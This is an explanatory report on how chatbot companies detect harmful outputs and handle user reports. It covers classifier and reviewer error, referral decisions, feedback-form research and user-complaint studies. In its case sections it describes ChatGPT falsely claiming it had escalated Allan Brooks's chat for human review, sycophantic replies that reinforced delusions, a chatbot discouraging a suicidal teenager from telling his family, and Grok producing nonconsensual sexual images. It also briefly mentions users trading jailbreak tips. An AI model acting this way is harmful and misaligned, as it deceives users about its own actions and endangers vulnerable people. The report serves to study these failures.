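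OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 1.25 million. Even if a classifier identified these messages perfectly, reviewing them would be a full day's work for 2,500 people, at 500 messages each. For most of these messages, a good reply matters more than human review, and a user being in crisis doesn't mean the model's output was harmful. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can alter the estimates considerably.

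### What reviewers add, and how often they are wrong

Reviewers can consider what a classifier's score leaves out. OpenAI says its automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance, so trained staff read flagged chats in context. For example, a user who asks for details about a gun might be writing a novel, and ten earlier messages about the plot would probably make that clear. A few serious cases get a longer investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts.

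That takes time, which a reviewer handling 500 cases a day doesn't have. Workers on an earlier labelling project for OpenAI had much lower quotas. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, whose workers in Kenya labelled passages of violent, hateful and sexual text to train a detector. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers described a quota of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama put it at 70. At 250 cases a day, the example's 2.7 million alerts would require about 11,000 reviewers, and at 70 a day about 39,000.

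Reviewers also disagree with one another. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed 71–77% of the time, according to the October 2025 post. Annotators' agreement with BabelSafe's labels on responses was similar. A second opinion would often change the outcome, although these cases were difficult and staff who apply one company's detailed rules may be more consistent.

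When most alerts are false, even a small rate of reviewer error produces many wrongful penalties. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of harmful outputs and 95% of acceptable ones. In the example, they would uphold about 225,600 of the correct alerts and about 125,000 of the false ones. More than a third of the resulting warnings, blocks or bans would be mistakes, even though both the classifier and the reviewers would appear accurate. The reviewers would also dismiss nearly 11,900 harmful outputs that the classifier had flagged.

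Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because reviewers cannot tell any better than classifiers whether a pictured person consented or an accusation is true. More context from the same account helps reviewers judge the user's intent, but it seldom helps them establish facts about someone else.

The volume of outputs also delays review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content. Late review can still lead to a ban or a correction of the model, but a person in immediate danger may need help within minutes.

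The risk is clearest where a safeguard requires a human decision. OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent in rare cases when both its system and its trained reviewers see possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the safeguards had not produced those alerts. Requiring a reviewer's agreement reduces false alarms to parents, but it adds another point where a true alarm can be delayed or lost.

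### Distress and privacy

Reviewing this material can harm the people who do it. *Time* reported that the Kenyan workers read graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and the four it interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early. Those workers were labelling training data, and their experience shows that automating detection moves some of the exposure to an earlier stage, when people read the examples a classifier learns from. It is not direct evidence about the people who review live chats today.

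Rodriguez and colleagues note that child-safety models help protect investigators from seeing large volumes of traumatic material. But better precision removes mainly harmless images from the queue, so each reviewer works through it faster and sees a higher proportion of abuse. Whether that makes the job easier depends on whether the company uses the saved time to shorten shifts or to assign more cases.

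Human review also reduces users' privacy. Sarah, who used to do this work at OpenAI, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center. OpenAI says that its safety reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Even with these limits, someone outside a private conversation still reads it.

A separate programme shows how hard it is to remove personal details. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Project Lily pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. It is meant to improve the model, for example by making it less sycophantic, not to find users who break the rules or decide what happens to their accounts. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details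 can get through.

Contractors who review ChatGPT conversations may also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives and what they have used the chatbot for, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI warns on its privacy filter page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Anthropic also uses human review for users who opt in, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

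Many users may not expect people to read their chats. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. 404 Media, which published Cox's article, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that telling users matters under European law, because the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient cannot identify them.

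The problem is harder in safety review. A contractor rating the tone of a reply can often do without the user's history, but someone judging a possible threat needs to know what the user said earlier and perhaps where they live. Removing that information protects the innocent users behind most alerts but makes human review much less useful.

### When detection succeeds and the decision fails

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account. Staff considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the case did not meet its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after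 the attack and later said that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

Detection worked by the usual measures, since the system flagged a dangerous user months before the shooting and reviewers agreed that the account broke the rules. A more accurate classifier might not have changed what happened next, because the dispute was over what the company should do with a correct alert. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

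Referring more people to the police could be justified because a missed attack can kill many people, while an unnecessary referral usually does much less harm. But very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. If, to use an invented figure, 1 in 1,000 accounts banned for violent content belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would give the police 999 other names for every future attacker, including novelists, angry teenagers and people in a mental health crisis. A police visit can itself be dangerous, and the fear of one may stop people from discussing violent thoughts with anybody. The real proportion is unknown, which is much of the reason the standard is hard to set.

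By April 2026 OpenAI was describing its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without discussing a target, a method and a time. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). At 2.5 billion outputs a day, that is roughly one referral for every billion outputs. To judge whether the new standard is right, outsiders would also need to know how many cases staff considered and declined, and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027.

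OpenAI is also letting software make some milder decisions. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. For attempts to find child abuse material, it has announced a warning and a 24-hour pause, with longer restrictions for repeated violations. A short pause does less harm to a wrongly flagged user than a permanent ban, so a company can tolerate more false alarms with short pauses. But neither measure includes alerting anyone outside the company about a person who may be about to hurt somebody.

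Sometimes a company has the means to detect a problem but never decides what to do about it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to him. This suggests that software could have picked out the conversation for review before it had gone on for weeks, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI was running those tools on his chats at the time.

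### What user reports relieve and what they inherit

Reports can direct reviewers to outputs that classifiers let pass. Suppose, again only for illustration, that users report 1 in 100 of the 12,500 missed outputs and 1 in 10,000 acceptable ones. The company would get 125 valid reports a day and about 250,000 others. Roughly one report in 2,000 would identify a missed output, so a reviewer handling 500 reports a day would find one every four working days, compared with one every 400 working days when reviewing random samples.

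That hundredfold improvement comes from the assumption that people are a hundred times more likely to report a harmful output than an acceptable one. Precision is still very low, and the company would need 500 reviewers to find 125 harmful outputs a day. Making the report button easier to use would not necessarily improve this ratio. If it doubled both reporting rates, the company would find 250 harmful outputs a day but need 1,000 reviewers. A form that helped users explain what was wrong might do more, if it let staff dismiss mistaken reports faster.

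User reports can also reveal a problem that nobody at the company is looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025, when some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Executives were already receiving emails from users about strange conversations that March, according to the version of the article listed by MIT Media Lab, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Adding reviewers to the existing queues would not have uncovered those conversations, because no queue existed for them.

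Reviewing a conversation intrudes less on privacy when a user has reported it, since that user has chosen to show it to the company. However, other people whose secrets appear in the chat have not made that choice, and the user may not realise how much of the conversation a reviewer will read. Reviewers are also still exposed to disturbing material, and staff who disagree about a classifier's alert will disagree about the same output when a user reports it.

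## What happens to a user's report

To report a problem, a user has to notice it, find a way to report it, choose a category and send enough of the conversation for a reviewer to understand it. The company's staff then have to sort the report, review it, act on it and reply. Each stage can lose information that the next one needs.

In an invented case, a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his two-year-old, and it answers with the adult dose. He notices the mistake only because he checks the packet.

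### Four ways to complain

A user's quickest option is to click the thumbs-down button, which rates a single reply. Companies use these ratings mostly to measure and improve quality. OpenAI, for example, used feedback on false answers to help train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. A user who believes an output is harmful or breaks the provider's rules can also file a safety report, which should reach staff who can investigate. A support ticket goes to customer service, which mostly handles accounts and bills but is the most likely to write back. Someone who believes content is illegal can send a legal notice, and some laws require the company to respond.

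Few companies have explained which of these to use. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, examined the published policies of 14 American text and image generators in late 2024, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Only five told users how to report problematic output in general, and six described a route for copyright complaints, though twelve said that users were ultimately responsible for their prompts, the output and how they used it.

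Some of the tools may have had a report button that their policies didn't mention. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products directly and found feedback tools in 32. But the buttons could be confusing. Some menus offered both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation", and others just said "Report" without explaining what it was for.

### Finding the button

Frik's team, which included two eBay employees, studied feedback tools in three steps. It first classified the designs of the 32 products along 16 dimensions, such as the button's location, the wording of the request and the form of the feedback. The products included ten dedicated AI tools, among them ChatGPT and Gemini, and features inside shopping sites, search engines and social apps. Next, 24 eBay specialists, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each scored three products on 11 usability criteria. Neither the dedicated AI tools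 nor the shopping features scored higher. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay users try to use it to report invented problems, such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

Some existing feedback buttons appeared only when the user hovered over a reply or held a finger on it, and a few products accepted feedback on their websites but not on phones. In the prototype, all 13 users noticed the thumbs icons below the output.

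People who noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons didn't always think they were the right place for a serious complaint. When the invented problem was potentially harmful, some participants skipped the thumbs and looked in menus for a reporting option or customer support. Some expected, or at least wanted, to report the problem to the chatbot itself. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs visible just below each output, with a label such as "Share feedback", and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for people who think a thumbs-down is too trivial for their complaint.

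A clear report button probably helps users more than a clear policy. The 25 social media users Zhang and colleagues interviewed had learned about flagging from friends, teachers, other people's posts or exploring the site. Only one had read a platform's policies to find out about it.

Most people don't click the rating button, even when it appears below every reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left at least one rating in 2% of conversations. These were professionals judging help with code, so the figures may be a poor guide to how often the public reports harmful replies.

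The same researchers tried to recover some of the missing feedback by using a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in the developers' next messages. The model found a signal in about 8% of turns, mostly negative, and human checkers agreed with 85% of the negative labels in a sample. This method doesn't require anyone to click a button, but it can't help if the father believes the wrong dose and thanks the chatbot for it.

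### Choosing a category

Suppose the father clicks thumbs-down and sees a menu of reasons. "Inaccurate" is correct, but it puts a dangerous dose in the same category as a wrong film release date. "Harmful", if the menu includes it, would be more useful to the company.

Frik and colleagues found that the menus always covered ordinary quality problems, such as accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put those options in a submenu or in a separate reporting process. Others used labels that only a developer would understand, such as "overactive refusal". In the user tests, participants took "unsafe" to mean mainly physical danger, not harassment, and doubted that they could tell whether something broke copyright or privacy law.

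The researchers recommend offering six to eight plain options, including "Other", and letting users choose more than one. They also recommend an optional text box big enough to encourage a proper explanation. They advise companies to keep the harm categories even if people rarely choose them. To reduce confusion, they combined several categories into "Offensive or biased", "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue".

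Combining categories makes the form easier to complete but the reports harder to sort. Reports of a crude joke and a dangerous dose could both be filed under "Inappropriate or harmful", and only the father's comment or the attached conversation would show which was urgent. One of Zhang's interviewees suggested having a single report button with an optional comment and letting software choose the category. That seems more practical for chatbots than it was for social media, because a language model can now read the comment and the conversation together.

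Some complaints don't fit any category of bad reply. The father may think a chatbot shouldn't recommend doses for small children at all. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the feedback tools of the time. They concluded that the tools encouraged quick, individual comments on performance and discouraged users from discussing problems together. They wanted companies to talk with the public about what these systems should be for.

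### What the report includes

The reviewer needs the father's question as well as the reply, because the dose in the reply would have been correct for an adult. Most of Frik's participants assumed that the company would receive the conversation automatically. They thought screenshots could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother to attach one. The researchers therefore recommend relying on the session record unless it is insufficient.

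Companies receive varying amounts of the conversation with a report, and users often can't tell from the form how much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed ratings of Anthropic's Claude, used every turn before the rated message. Anthropic keeps this feedback longer than ordinary chats. Most of the products Frik's team examined had no notice explaining what data would go with users' feedback, who would see it or how the company would use it. Some notices appeared only after the product had sent the thumbs-down.

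Sending the conversation also exposes the reporter, who has to include their own prompts along with the bad reply. A person who flags a social media post, by contrast, is complaining about somebody else. A chatbot user who was experimenting with a violent story may worry that the company will punish them instead of fixing the model. A clear notice beside the "Submit" button would let users decide whether to send the report.

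Some useful facts are not in the conversation. The father can add that he checked the packet in time, or that his child is in hospital. He probably doesn't know which version of the model he used, so the company should record that automatically.

A relative or friend may know more about the harm than the user does. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports through a survey that also accepted second-hand accounts. Its form for those accounts asks how old the affected person is, which chatbot they used, and how their behaviour or emotions changed. A relative or friend without access to the chat can't report the harm through a thumbs-down button.

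### Triage and review

Triage means deciding which reports to review first. If people rated ChatGPT's replies as often as Google's developers rated theirs, 2.5 billion replies a day would produce about 15 million ratings. That would be too many for staff to read, even though more than 99% of replies would have no rating.

Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, a design guide for reporting bad AI output, suggests giving priority to reports of inappropriate content. It also tells companies to decide in advance how to handle complaints that reflect prejudice, such as objections to pictures of same-sex couples. Software could help set priorities by reading the conversation attached to a report. It could then move a thumbs-down on advice about a child's medicine up the queue, even if the user left no comment.

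Users disagree about whether platforms should review some reports before others. Five of Zhang's interviewees thought that some kinds of content deserved priority, and two of them named threats to life. Seven thought that platforms should treat all flags equally. With a long queue, equal treatment would leave the father's report waiting behind thousands of complaints about tone.

When a reviewer opens the report, they have to decide whether the reply was harmful and whether the model is likely to repeat it. The second question is harder because the model's replies to the same prompt vary. Suppose the model gives the adult dose in 1 of every 50 replies to this question. A reviewer who runs the prompt ten times has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing no error and may wrongly dismiss the report. They would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

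### What the company can do

The right action depends on whether the problem lies in one item, one user's behaviour or the system.

| Action | What it can fix | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a shared chat or image | Further exposure to that item | The model can produce another one |
| Warn or ban a user | Deliberate misuse | Doesn't help if the user did nothing wrong |
| Add a classifier rule or blocklist entry | Similar outputs for everyone | May block harmless outputs |
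| Change the model's standing instructions | A widespread habit, often quickly | May change unrelated replies |
| Retrain the model or classifier | A fault that simpler changes can't fix | Takes longer and may introduce new faults |
| Withdraw a model version | A serious fault in that version | Removes its improvements too |

After the father's report, the company could add a rule that checks doses against the patient's age, which could protect other families immediately while it retrains the model. If the fault appeared with a recent update, restoring the previous version might be safer, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

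Withdrawing a model can hurt people who have become attached to it. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) draws on November 2025 interviews with 20 users of AI companions, one of whom described a change of model as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". A company may still be right to withdraw a harmful version, but it should expect new complaints.

### What the reporter hears back

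YouTube thanks people who flag a video and tells them nothing more, while Facebook has an inbox where users can check on their reports. Zhang's interviewees wanted something like package tracking, with a notice when the report arrived, updates during the review and a final decision. Without updates, several went back to check whether the post was still there. Others guessed how the process worked. Some thought software made every decision, and some thought people reviewed each flag or checked the software's choices.

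Users also report less when they get no response. Interviewees who felt ignored said they were less likely to flag again, and one had started flagging only posts that seemed worth the effort. A chatbot company that doesn't respond to reports could lose reports of new faults, even if staff had read the earlier ones and acted on them.

Frik and colleagues recommend thanking users, assuring them that the company takes feedback seriously, telling them that it probably won't contact them individually, and linking to customer support. Their participants said that a form designed for AI problems made them more confident that the company was paying attention. However, the study tested a prototype and didn't measure whether better forms led to more fixes, so a company could gain that confidence without fixing more problems. All the specialists and test users came from eBay, which funded the work and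 plans to use a version of the prototype. The usability advice probably applies elsewhere, but people reporting a frightening chatbot may behave differently from people reporting a bad product description.

Some of the companion users described responses much worse than silence. One said that a lead developer had blamed users for the problems they reported, and that the company deleted negative posts. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to bypass the app's safeguards. A third had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for more than a month. The researchers didn't try to verify these accounts, and 20 interviews can't show how common such treatment is.

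People whose harmless requests get blocked need a reply too. Only five of the 14 policies that Gao's team studied clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or removed outputs. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

Gao and colleagues also searched Reddit for discussions of moderation in creative work with six AI tools. They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. Users of all six tools gave examples of the systems correctly blocking malicious requests. But users of five tools complained that the systems also blocked harmless prompts. One user believed that an image generator had banned the word "headshot" because of its violent meaning. Users of five tools also complained about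 unclear explanations, and users of three described poor support for appeals, with one person waiting five months to recover an account.

The sample shows what people do when they get no useful explanation, but not how often moderation fails, because the researchers had searched for words such as "censor" and "ban". Some users asked the chatbot why it had blocked them and got answers that made no sense. As one user pointed out, ChatGPT has no information about the real reason and will make one up. The researchers recommend clear steps for reporting bad output that detection missed, and a working appeals process for output it wrongly blocked.

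### The Allan Brooks case

Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, tried to report the problem in 2025. He first told the chatbot, as some of Frik's participants would later expect to do. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for review by OpenAI. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review.

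ChatGPT's claims about reporting the chat were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that ChatGPT could neither request a human review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged the chat. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the claims were convincing enough to make him wonder whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left. Brooks, who had no experience at the company, could easily have believed that he had made a report and stopped there.

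Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm, offering the full transcripts and warning that other people might be less lucky. After an automated exchange, he received a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team. In the next reply, support explained that chatbots can make things up and encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. He sent more details and files of excerpts, but support still didn't address them.

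Adler later ran the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released earlier in 2025. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. These figures are high, but they are harder to interpret without the classifiers' false-positive rate on ordinary, friendly chats.

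OpenAI may not have been running these classifiers on live chats, in which case it failed to detect the problem. If it was running them, it had the warning and failed to act on it. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which fits either explanation.

Brooks's first complaint never reached OpenAI as a report because he sent it to ChatGPT, which couldn't contact the company. The chatbot needed either to tell him this or to direct him to a form that would reach the company.

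His emails reached support staff, but they didn't pass his detailed account of serious harm to people who could investigate. Telling him to use the thumbs-down made this worse, because it rates a single reply, while email let him explain a month of conversation. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many support workers aren't equipped to help people in crisis. He recommends staffing those teams properly. Clear rules for when to forward a complaint would also help, because a support worker doesn't need psychiatric training to recognise a request for the safety team.

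OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved replies to people in distress, directed more users to professional help and encouraged breaks during long sessions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) lists further plans OpenAI announced after a 16-year-old user died, including easier access to emergency services, help reaching trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers. Santa Clara University reports Adler's warning that companies are more inclined to publish information that makes them look good, so these announcements are weak evidence of how well the changes work.

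These changes could prevent some conversations from becoming as dangerous as Brooks's, but they don't address how support handles a complaint about one. Adler also recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and testing whether they describe those features honestly. People already try to report problems through the chatbot, so a company could go further and let it open a real report form, with the conversation attached and a reference number issued outside the chat so that the user can confirm the report exists.

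## Which harmful outputs users notice and report

Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI only after he realised that his mathematical breakthrough was not real. While he still believed in it, he saw nothing to report, so even a perfect reporting form would not have helped.

People report a harmful output only if they see it, recognise the harm and want the company to know. Someone insulted by a chatbot usually meets all three conditions. Someone who asked for help with a crime knows what they received but doesn't want to report it. Someone who gets a convincing wrong answer might be willing to report it but doesn't know it is wrong. When an output harms someone outside the conversation, that person may not see it until later, if at all.

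### The user is harmed and knows it

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined what people complain about in Reddit discussions of seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. After filtering, the dataset contained 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model identified the problems users described and sorted them into seven categories from the US government's framework for managing AI risks. On 200 entries that the researchers had also coded by hand, the model chose the right category 87% of the time.

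| Category | Share of problems | Example from the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% | Citations of academic articles that don't exist |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% | No obvious way to open the Gemini app on a phone |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% | Safeguards that a user could easily talk the model out of |
| Safe | 6.4% | Advice to switch off a website's security protection |
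| Fair | 4.5% | A hint that a user's cancer was partly their own fault |
| Privacy | 3.9% | Stored personal information that a user could not delete |
| Explainable | 1.2% | Answers with no clear reasoning behind them |

Most of these complaints are about a tool that did its job badly, but this doesn't mean that bias and breaches of privacy are rare. Li and colleagues suggest that people mostly report what is obvious in daily use, such as a factual error or an outage, and that unfairness may be harder to see. The user with cancer recognised the hint because other people had made similar remarks. But someone who gets worse career advice because of a foreign name has no other answer to compare it with, unless they take part in an organised audit.

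Recognising a harm can also take expertise. The user who complained about the website advice was debugging and knew that following it would open a "massive security flaw", which ChatGPT hadn't mentioned. A beginner might have followed the same advice without noticing the flaw, so whether an output produces a complaint depends partly on who receives it.

These complaints were Reddit posts, and many of the people who wrote them may never have contacted the company. Some users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude said they had, but that their feedback or support emails went unanswered. ChatGPT attracted more safety complaints than its share of the discussion would predict, and Claude attracted more about instability, but these figures are a poor way to compare companies. The researchers didn't know how many conversations the complaints came from, and people may use the products for different things.

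Unwanted sexual messages from companion apps are a good example of a harm that the user can judge better than anyone. A sexual message from a chatbot is harassment if the user wanted a friend, but the same message may be a paid feature for a user who wanted a lover. The recipient needs no expertise to recognize an unwanted advance, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist in 2023 that it loved him.

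The complaints that reach a company may still be about something other than the harm. Many people fell in love with their companions on Replika, an app that once ran on OpenAI's technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies", Steven Adler recalled in the article that Khaleej Times republished. They were objecting to the loss of a service, but safety staff at OpenAI saw the same posts as a sign that people had come to depend on it.

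Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model by asking about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. A user with an eating disorder might have wanted that guidance and not complained about it.

### The user wanted the output

People who set out to get a harmful output have no reason to report it and might lose their accounts if they did, so any feedback they give is more likely to be a thumbs-up.

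Some users who welcome harmful outputs discuss them online instead of reporting them. One Reddit user in Li's data praised Mistral's model as "very uncensored" and recommended its gore and sex scenes. Another found it "hilarious" how little effort it took to get offensive answers from DeepSeek. Neither was complaining, but the researchers sensibly counted both posts as evidence of risk. Telegram users have exchanged tips on making sexual images with Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Company staff who read such forums can learn about weaknesses that users wouldn't report. But people who want a trick to keep working have good reason to discuss it in private.

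A few users change their minds about harmful outputs they asked for. A teenager who asks for an extreme diet may recover and later want the company to know what the chatbot recommended. Reporting it could help other teenagers, if the report form accepts a conversation from a year ago. Late reports can't be the main way to find such outputs, because the people most at risk are the least likely to send a report at the time.

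### The user is deceived

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income.

The researchers also asked, in an open question, whether people check the results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check. Another 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter of those who answered said they compare the output with other sources, often through a search engine. A few compare several AI tools, which won't reveal an error the tools share.

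These figures probably overstate how careful the respondents are, since people like to describe themselves as careful. Some said they check because the topic is important or because a mistake would embarrass them at work. Those who don't check said that the task was trivial, that checking defeats the purpose of a quick answer, or that they trust the tool. One checked at first but stopped after growing "more trusting of its responses". Users can therefore become less likely to catch a chatbot's errors when it is usually right.

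About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who rely on this habit won't check errors that look plausible. AI Overviews' advice that people with pancreatic cancer avoid fatty food was probably such an error, because it sounds like ordinary medical caution.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive the same false answer. If it looks odd, 500 check it, 400 of them find the error, and 1% of those report it, so the company gets four reports. If it looks plausible, only 100 check it and 50 find the error. At the same 1% reporting rate, the company gets one report for every 2,000 people who receive the answer. The more convincing error produces an eighth as many reports, although it probably does more damage.

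The survey did not ask how often people report the mistakes they find. Respondents reacted well to messages saying that they could give feedback and that it improves the product, and they preferred these to vague warnings that AI can be wrong. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells AI products, so their advice to show people fewer warnings deserves some caution. Still, the result suggests that many users would be willing to help if they could spot the errors.

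### The user is pleased

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received strange emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The writers said it understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

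Many of the people who emailed OpenAI were apparently delighted and had no complaint, so they might not have answered a form that asked what had gone wrong. Yet their emails gave OpenAI an early view of a problem it was not monitoring for.

A month later, user feedback helped make the problem worse by contributing to a sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. In tests of several versions, users preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the *Times*. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose the version users preferred.

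In wider use, vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential".

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could have contributed to the flattery because of how OpenAI trains its models. The company scores replies on several signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. It believes that the update's changes, including the new signal from clicks, together weakened the main signal. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds one third. A model can therefore become sycophantic without any user asking for it,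 if enough users prefer the flattering replies.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The emails and the clicks both came from satisfied users, but staff could read an email and wonder why somebody thought a chatbot was revealing the secrets of the universe. A click records only approval, and training that rewards approval will produce more of whatever earned it. Companies should therefore read unsolicited messages, even those full of praise, and should not treat a high rating as evidence that a reply was safe.

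The public complaints in April about a sudden change for the worse also had a limited effect. OpenAI restored a version from late March that was less sycophantic, but Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates, including the restored one, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

Users later complained about the opposite problem. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Experts judged it safer, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be a friend again, and customers could choose a "friendly" personality. That may be a reasonable choice for most adults. But a company that only counted complaints would have found reasons both to remove the flattery and to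 bring some of it back.

Heavy use isn't a reliable sign that people are doing well either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely people may simply use it more, but it suggests that some of a company's heaviest users are among its most troubled.

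Relatives may notice what these users can't, if they know about the conversations. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died the following month. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. Such outputs can hide the danger from the people who would have reported it.

### The harmed person is somebody else

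Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk also controls. In late 2025 anyone could reply to a photo on X, ask the account to alter it and get the result in the same public thread. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's. Users were soon asking Grok to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses.

The people making these requests were getting what they wanted. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) sampled posts from 25 December to 1 January and found that 95% of those mentioning Grok's account were replies to somebody else, and that 83% of the requesters appeared to be male. Posting the altered pictures publicly made the abuse worse, but it also meant that a woman could find the picture under her own post and that bystanders could see it.

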